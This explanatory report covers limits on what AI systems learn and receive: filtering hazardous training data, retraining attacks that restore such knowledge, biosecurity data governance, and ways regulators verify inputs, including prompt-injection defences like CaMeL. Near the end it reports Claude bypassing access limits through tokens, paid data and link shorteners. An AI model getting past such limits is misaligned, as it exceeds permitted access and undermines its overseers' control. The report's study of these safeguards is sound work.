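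Neither method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two abilities depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### How much retraining restores the knowledge

Someone with an open-weight model can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about the target subjects. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier researchers had consistently needed only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

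The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how many steps it would take to overcome the resistance. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its tests and datasets, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

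Later experiments tried to make the ignorance last longer. O'Brien and colleagues had added false biology to the training data, but this did not clearly help and often raised the hazardous score. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. They removed medical documents that made up 20 percent of the training tokens, then used some of them as negative examples. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make the correct next word more likely. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the correct next word in a medical document less likely.

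The table shows how much text on the withheld subject each model needed before it regained the ability of an unfiltered model.

| Model and withheld subject | Safeguard | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, weapons-related biology | Filtering | Still resisting at 305 million |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Removable parameters | 92 million |
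| 254 million parameters, biology | Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Filtering with negative examples | 2.09 million |

Negative examples increased the text needed for retraining from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, but that is still only about 20 novels. They caused little loss of general ability and slightly more loss of ability in biology than filtering alone. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed.

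The gap between the first row and the medical results probably comes mostly from differences in the tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, and it could achieve much of that by learning vocabulary and phrasing. The unfiltered model was also small and knew little medicine, so the target was low. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested knowledge of specialist facts. All the experiments used stand-ins for dangerous abilities, so none of these figures measures how much work it would take to restore a real one.

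### When a user supplies the missing fact

A user who has the missing information can put it in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the summary. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the summary, even though they hadn't learned the information in training.

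A safeguard called circuit breaking helped with this. It changes a trained model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, and models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when given the summary. But when the researchers retrained the models and then supplied the summary, every combination of safeguards failed.

Data filtering restricts what a model learns in training but not what it receives at runtime. The RealPage judgment does almost the reverse, letting the software learn from rivals' old leases but generally keeping their private data out at runtime. The difference makes sense partly because rents go out of date, whereas a method for making a weapon may remain dangerous for decades. RealPage also runs its own software and can control what data it receives, but nobody can control what a user types into a downloaded model.

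A company that hosts its own model is in a better position because it can restrict what the model retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. They also point out that if a search tool can find a fact, the user could probably find it without the model. This reduces the danger the model adds, but a model that explains and combines what it finds may still help a beginner considerably.

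Rathi and Radford argue that filtering is useful even for a hosted model that needs runtime controls anyway, because a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at greater length, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. Open-weight models may have no monitoring program. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns that companies seem to treat filtering as a robust solution for these models when it is not enough on its own. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

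### Evidence from the largest models

Better reasoning could weaken filtering. A large model may learn a subject from the few documents that slip past the filter, or it may infer missing facts from permitted ones, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models.

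Companies' models provide little evidence either way. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found the filtering ineffective. The review adds that such results are hard to compare because developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. The filter for gpt-oss may have been poor, or filtering may work less well on a more capable model.

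Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies have the resources for this research but are "incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks from AI. In April, it tested a leading unreleased model with the developer's biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of expert-level biology and biosecurity knowledge. It is unclear from this result whether the developer had filtered the training data. If it had, the model still retained a great deal of expert knowledge, and the developer relied heavily on the runtime filter to keep that knowledge from users.

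### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. The developers of two such model families, Evo and ESM, left out training data such as the DNA sequences of viruses that infect humans. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, this greatly reduced the models' performance on dangerous tasks and left useful abilities intact.

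Hazardous data may be easier to exclude from a model trained on biological sequences than from a language model. A sequence database usually records which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses without guessing from a document's wording whether it is hazardous. But related organisms share genes and patterns, so a model may still learn something about an excluded virus from relatives left in the data.

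Leaving a sequence out of one model's training data also does not remove it from public databases. If the developer releases the model's parameters, someone else can download the missing sequences and train the model on them. The language-model experiments suggest that excluding data makes this harder but not impossible. Those experiments tested knowledge of written text, so they cannot show how much training a biological model would need.

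### Biosecurity data levels

A more ambitious proposal would restrict the most dangerous data before any developer can train on them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts types of biological data into levels according to how much each type would be likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. It proposes technical restrictions that match the risk at each level and a system for governing newly created data. Most biological data would stay open, with about 1 percent restricted, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

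Controlling access to hazardous data differs from data filtering because one rule would cover every developer who needs the data, including those who would never filter voluntarily. It works only for data that are not yet public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web, and compares the proposed controls to those on sensitive health records. The controls would therefore help more with data from future experiments than with the many viral sequences that scientists have already published.

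The plan also suits biological models better than general-purpose ones. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss this distinction in *Scaling Laws*. A biological model needs large, organized sets of measurements, which an institution can require people to apply for, but a language model can learn from textbooks, papers and websites already in circulation.

Supporters can point to broad backing among scientists, though accounts differ on what those scientists endorsed. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. The abstract of the *Science* paper describes a less specific appeal to prevent certain uses of AI systems, which the researchers endorsed after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

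The main worry is that access controls would slow defensive research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Vaccine developers began work in January 2020 from a genome sequence that scientists had posted online. If they had needed approval first, even a short delay could have mattered, so the system would need a fast route for emergencies. But the people running that route would have to decide quickly whom to trust, when nobody knew much about the virus.

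Restrictions could also add to the obstacles researchers already face. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data are held in separate, poorly integrated systems, which holds back research. Judd nevertheless favours managed access. A single application process covering many datasets could improve on the present arrangement, but a separate process for each dataset would make it worse. Meanwhile, US policy is moving towards larger collections, as the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets.

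*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a US National Academies finding that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. This scarcity makes controls on data more powerful, because a developer without access to a restricted dataset may have no substitute. For the same reason, the controls also hinder honest researchers more.

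Another option is to control access to the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organization, to vary access to biological AI tools according to their risk. The two could work together. A vetted scientist could use a tool trained on restricted data without receiving the data, and the tool's operator could watch for misuse, which a rule about training data cannot do.

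## How can a regulator check what a system was given?

A regulator can read a company's records and code, question its staff under oath, and run the software again with the forbidden data changed. These methods work fairly well at runtime, when each answer draws on particular records. They work less well for training, because a finished model contains no list of what it learned from, and tests that try to reconstruct one from the model are often unreliable. AI agents that gather their own data are even harder to check.

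### What records can and cannot show

Companies keep records of their data for their own reasons. A pricing company has contracts with the landlords that supply its data, dated database entries, and usually logs of which program read which table. An inspector who wants to know whether the software used a rival's rents on 3 March can look for the query in those logs. Measuring the software's effect on rents is much harder. Calder-Wang and Kim needed 15 years of data and a model of how renters choose apartments, and their answer remains disputed.

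The inspector can also change the software's inputs and rerun it. Suppose it recommends $2,150 for an apartment. The inspector raises every rent in a rival's private records by $300, leaves everything else alone and runs the software again. If the recommendation changes to $2,180, the software used the rival's data, whatever the company claimed in its documents. Computer scientists call the property being tested "noninterference", which means that changing a secret input doesn't change the output.

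An unchanged price is weaker evidence, because the software may use the rival's data only in some situations. If it does so for 1 percent of apartments, a check of 100 randomly chosen apartments has a 37 percent chance of missing it. With 300 apartments, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

Copies are a more serious difficulty. Anyone with access can duplicate a database in minutes without changing the original, so an inspector who finds no prohibited data in one database cannot rule out another version that contains it. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI) also points out that RealPage is still allowed to collect landlords' private data. Finding rivals' current leases on its servers therefore does not by itself prove a violation, and the inspector must also establish which program read them and for what purpose.

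Training leaves even less evidence of what data was used. A model trained on 11-month-old leases, which the judgment forbids, would look much like one trained on 13-month-old leases, which it allows.

### Monitors with access to the code

The RealPage and Agri Stats judgments both provide for a monitor whom the government selects and the court appoints. Each company may suggest three candidates and must pay the monitor and any consultants the monitor hires. Employees may speak to the monitor without reprisal. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance.

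The Justice Department's proposed judgment lets the monitor obtain the code of RealPage's pricing products and the "pseudocode", a plain-language description of the steps a program takes. A lawyer can read pseudocode, but it may be vague or out of date. A line such as "take the average rent of nearby buildings" could refer to advertised rents or private ones, and a reader would need the code and the table it reads from to tell which. The Justice Department says it wants its own access to the code for "independent verification".

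Code doesn't show which records an engineer fed into a training run, so RealPage must also supply documents on how it trains its models and whether it uses or shares nonpublic data. The judgment does not specifically list the training datasets, but the monitor's general right of access to the company's records should cover them, subject to protection for trade secrets.

All this requires someone who can read the material. AAI asked the government to choose a monitor with the necessary expertise, and the judgment sets no technical qualifications for the monitor. An antitrust lawyer used to searching emails for signs of price-fixing could easily overlook a forbidden variable in a training script.

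The Agri Stats monitor has a simpler job, because anyone with the underlying data can count the processors behind an average, work out the largest share and check the dates. According to the Federal Register, Agri Stats must send the government copies of all its revised reports within 30 days after the judgment is entered and give 60 days' notice of most new types of report. If its subsidiary wants to add a price category, it normally has to hand over the raw data and the names of the contributing processors.

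This monitor may serve for seven years, though the government can end the term early. RealPage's monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The RealPage judgment can last seven years, so it could have no monitor for its last two years or so, although the government keeps its own right to inspect code and records.

The monitor's reports on RealPage go to the government, which may release them only in legal proceedings or where the law requires it, so tenants will probably never see the findings. This secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also prevents outside economists from checking whether the data rules work.

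### Sworn statements and the power to reopen

RealPage's general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules on data and software features. Its pricing advisers must swear that they have not passed on other owners' data. Twice a year, a compliance officer must audit the software features and check that RealPage has removed the borrowed data for any new building that now has two years of its own data.

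The judgment does not schedule any such audit of training data. On that subject, the compliance officer swears only that RealPage has taken "reasonable steps" to comply. The general counsel's certificate is stricter, but a lawyer will normally have to rely on what the engineers report. A sworn statement cannot detect a violation, but it gives a named person a reason to ask the engineers for proof, because that person risks prosecution for a knowingly false answer.

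The terms for Pinnacle, one of the landlords, use certificates differently. The Justice Department explains that if Pinnacle adopts another company's pricing software, it must accept a monitor unless the vendor certifies that the product meets the limits on competitors' data. This gives Pinnacle a reason to demand the certificate and vendors a reason to build software that qualifies. The weakness is that the vendor is vouching for its own product. Pinnacle must also audit its revenue management staff every year, along with a random selection of the employees who run its properties, so that no property manager can count on being left out.

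If a company breaks the terms, the government can ask the court to hold it in contempt. Courts in the United States usually require "clear and convincing" evidence, but RealPage and Agri Stats agreed to a lower standard, under which the government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The government can also sue over a violation for up to four years after either judgment expires, which matters when a forbidden training run is discovered late.

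The government can reopen the RealPage case within five years even if RealPage has obeyed every term. To seek more relief, such as new limits on data, it must show a reasonable probability that the judgment did not fully repair the harm. For this reason, AAI wants the government to watch rents in the markets named in the complaint. High rents could help an inspector decide where to look, but they would not show which data the software used.

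### Orders to delete or retrain a model

If a regulator finds that a company trained a model on improper data and orders only the data deleted, the company still benefits from having used them. The FTC has therefore ordered several companies to destroy the models too. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data for political profiling, to destroy algorithms derived from those data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built from its users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. European regulators may have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities, advised in 2024 that an authority could order a developer to erase an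 unlawfully trained model.

RealPage must retrain any models that do not already comply, using permitted data. This is probably a modest burden. The judgment's definition of training mentions random forests, which average the predictions of many simple decision trees, and an ordinary server can often rebuild such a model in hours. But a large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so a court might hesitate to order retraining over a few thousand records.

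A developer can prepare for deletion before training a system. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one record means retraining one model, or about 5 percent of the total work. But if 100 improper records are scattered at random, each part has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one, so the developer will probably have to retrain nearly everything. The method therefore suits one person's deletion request much better than a large violation.

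Adjusting the finished model to "unlearn" the data is cheaper. But in the experiments on hazardous knowledge, further training generally restored what a model had unlearned much faster than it taught a model the same things for the first time. What a deleted model learned may also persist in another model, if the company trained that one on the deleted model's answers. An order can cover such models, as the Cambridge Analytica order covered derived algorithms, but someone has to know that they exist.

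### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name large public datasets and to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, including where the data came from and how they selected it, and give this documentation to regulators on request.

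California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop each system. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when they were collected, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

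These summaries could help a newspaper discover that a developer scraped its website, but they are too coarse to show whether a particular article, lease or medical record was in the data. They would not have helped tenants either, since software that predicts lease renewals is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI. The regulator's right to see the detailed documentation is more useful for enforcing an input restriction, because a developer can disclose more to an official than it would publish where competitors could read it.

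### Logs of where data came from

A provenance log records each dataset's source, date and permitted uses, and every later change to it. If the first entry is wrong, the log will be inaccurate even if every later change is recorded correctly. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent, with error rates above 50 percent in the licences they did list. A developer that copied those labels into its log would copy the errors too.

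To stop a developer from rewriting the log later, a regulator can ask for a hash of each dataset before training. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single rent in the file changes the code. The regulator can use the hash to prove that a dataset is the one the developer registered, but not that the developer trained the model on that dataset alone.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give a verifier the training data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier repeats some stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. It also checks whether each copy performs unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on. The method caught every form of cheating known from earlier research. However, the verifier must see the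 training data, and it could still miss a small amount of extra data.

### Testing a model for a particular record

If there is no log, an auditor can examine the model itself. A membership test tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on models tending to fit examples they trained on slightly better than similar examples they did not train on.

The results depend heavily on the model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) tested a small image classifier and identified 8.4 percent of its training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of other images. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that most such tests barely beat guessing on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. One reason is that training uses most texts only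 about once.

Even with the better figures, a test result is weak evidence about any one record. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 leases, of which 100 were in the training data. At the image classifier's rates, the test would flag about 8 of those 100 and about 10 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged leases would not have been in the training data.

The same test detects a large violation much more reliably. If a company trained on all 10,000 leases, the auditor should expect about 840 flags, compared with about 10 if it trained on none. The total can therefore prove a violation even though no single flag can. This suits many input restrictions, since a regulator usually cares more about whether a company used a whole class of forbidden data than about any one record.

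The auditor still has to know the rate of false accusations, which requires comparable records that were certainly not in the training data. Such records are hard to find when the rule concerns the age of data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that several published tests seemed to work because the texts in the training data came from different dates or sources than the texts outside it. Methods that never used the model did better at telling the two groups apart. A test of whether RealPage had trained on leases less than a year old could fail in the same way, because recent leases also have different rents.

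Planted records avoid this problem. A monitor could invent 1,000 similar leases, choose one at random and place it among the data RealPage may not train on. If the model never trained on that lease, the chance that it would fit it better than the other 999 is one in a thousand. A single lease may affect the model too little for the test to detect, so the monitor would probably need to plant several. Differential privacy makes detection harder because it is designed to hide whether any one record was present.

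### Labels that travel with the data

Instead of looking for violations afterwards, a company can build software that blocks them. Denning (1976) set out the basic method in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every piece of data carries a label, a rule says how labels combine, and another says where data with each label may go. If a value depends on a and b, then

label(result) = label(a) ⊕ label(b),

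where ⊕ gives the least restrictive label that respects both.

For rents, a figure's label can be the set of landlords whose private data affected it, and combining two labels means taking their union. Public data have an empty label. The software may show a figure to a landlord only if its label contains no other landlord.

| Figure | Amount | Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rent in landlord A's leases | $2,000 | A | A |
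| Average advertised rent nearby | $2,100 | Empty | Anyone |
| Average rent in landlord B's leases | $2,200 | B | B |
| Price from the first two figures | $2,050 | A | A |
| Price from all three figures | $2,100 | A and B | Neither landlord |

The price of $2,050 uses both private and public data and inherits the private label, so A may see it but B may not. The last price happens to equal the public average. An official who saw only the number could not tell the two apart, but the software can, because the label records how the figure was calculated.

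Labels must also follow indirect influence. Suppose the program recommends $2,120 if B's average rent is above $2,150, and $2,050 otherwise. Either recommendation reveals whether B's average is above $2,150, even though neither is a figure from B's leases. Denning's method therefore adds the condition's label to whatever the program computes under that condition.

Labels accumulate, which is the usual complaint about them. A model trained on every landlord's leases carries every landlord's label, and so does each recommendation it makes, so nobody would be allowed to see the recommendations. To be usable, the system needs a rule for removing labels under stated conditions, which computer scientists call declassification. The RealPage judgment's training rule is similar in letting patterns from rivals' leases reach other landlords once the leases are old enough and no longer active. Software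 could check the dates automatically, but people would have to decide whether 12 months is long enough.

Language models make the problem worse because any document in the prompt might affect any word of the answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) proposes keeping only the labels of the documents that influenced the answer. In a test with an AI agent, this gave a less restrictive label than keeping every document's label in more than 85 percent of cases. The improvement depends on correctly judging which documents influenced the answer.

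*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a stricter system. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads outside documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of every value and blocks any action that the rules forbid. With this protection, an agent completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent without it. That drop seems acceptable where a leak would do serious harm.

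No such system can correct a label that was wrong from the start. If a landlord types in a rival's actual rents and the software labels them as the landlord's own, every later step will treat them as permitted.

### Agents that collect their own data

The methods described so far assume somebody chose the data in advance. An AI agent with a web browser chooses for itself what to read, so no complete list of inputs exists before it starts. The simplest restriction is an instruction not to use certain sources, but this works only if the agent follows it.

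Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude bypassed limits on what it could access. In some, Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Those limits were built into the software, not just stated in an instruction, but they still failed, presumably because the tool did not recognize where a shortened link led. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

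OpenAI took a similar step for training, announcing in October 2026 that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access while they trained. The announcement followed what Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, calls a series of incidents. The company blamed the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). In other words, it could not rely on a model to respect a boundary, its own staff to notice a breach in time, or websites to keep the model out.

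OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes containing models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research and closely monitoring their behaviour once the company uses them internally. Monitoring can limit the damage, but it comes too late to protect the first data an agent reaches. If staff needed 30 seconds to halt a program that makes 20 requests a second, the program could make 600 requests before it stopped. Removing the agent's connection to the data is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

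Isolation also makes inspection easier. If a model can read only stored copies of web pages, someone had to store each copy, and a regulator can ask for a list of them. The list is reliable only as long as the model remains isolated.

An agent that books flights or sets rents cannot work this way, because it needs current information. Its operator can instead send every request through a gateway the agent cannot change. The gateway blocks sources not on an approved list and records each page the agent opens and each password or access token it uses. A regulator could examine a sample of these records, much as a monitor examines database queries.

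The records would still not always show whether the information a system received was public. A landlord's AI agent might write to a competing building and ask about rents as if it were looking for an apartment. Under the RealPage judgment, what a landlord tells a prospective renter counts as public, but the renter must be a "natural person". An AI agent is not one, so the answer it receives might count as public only if the building would have told a human the same thing. The gateway's log would contain the whole conversation, but not what the building would have told a human.
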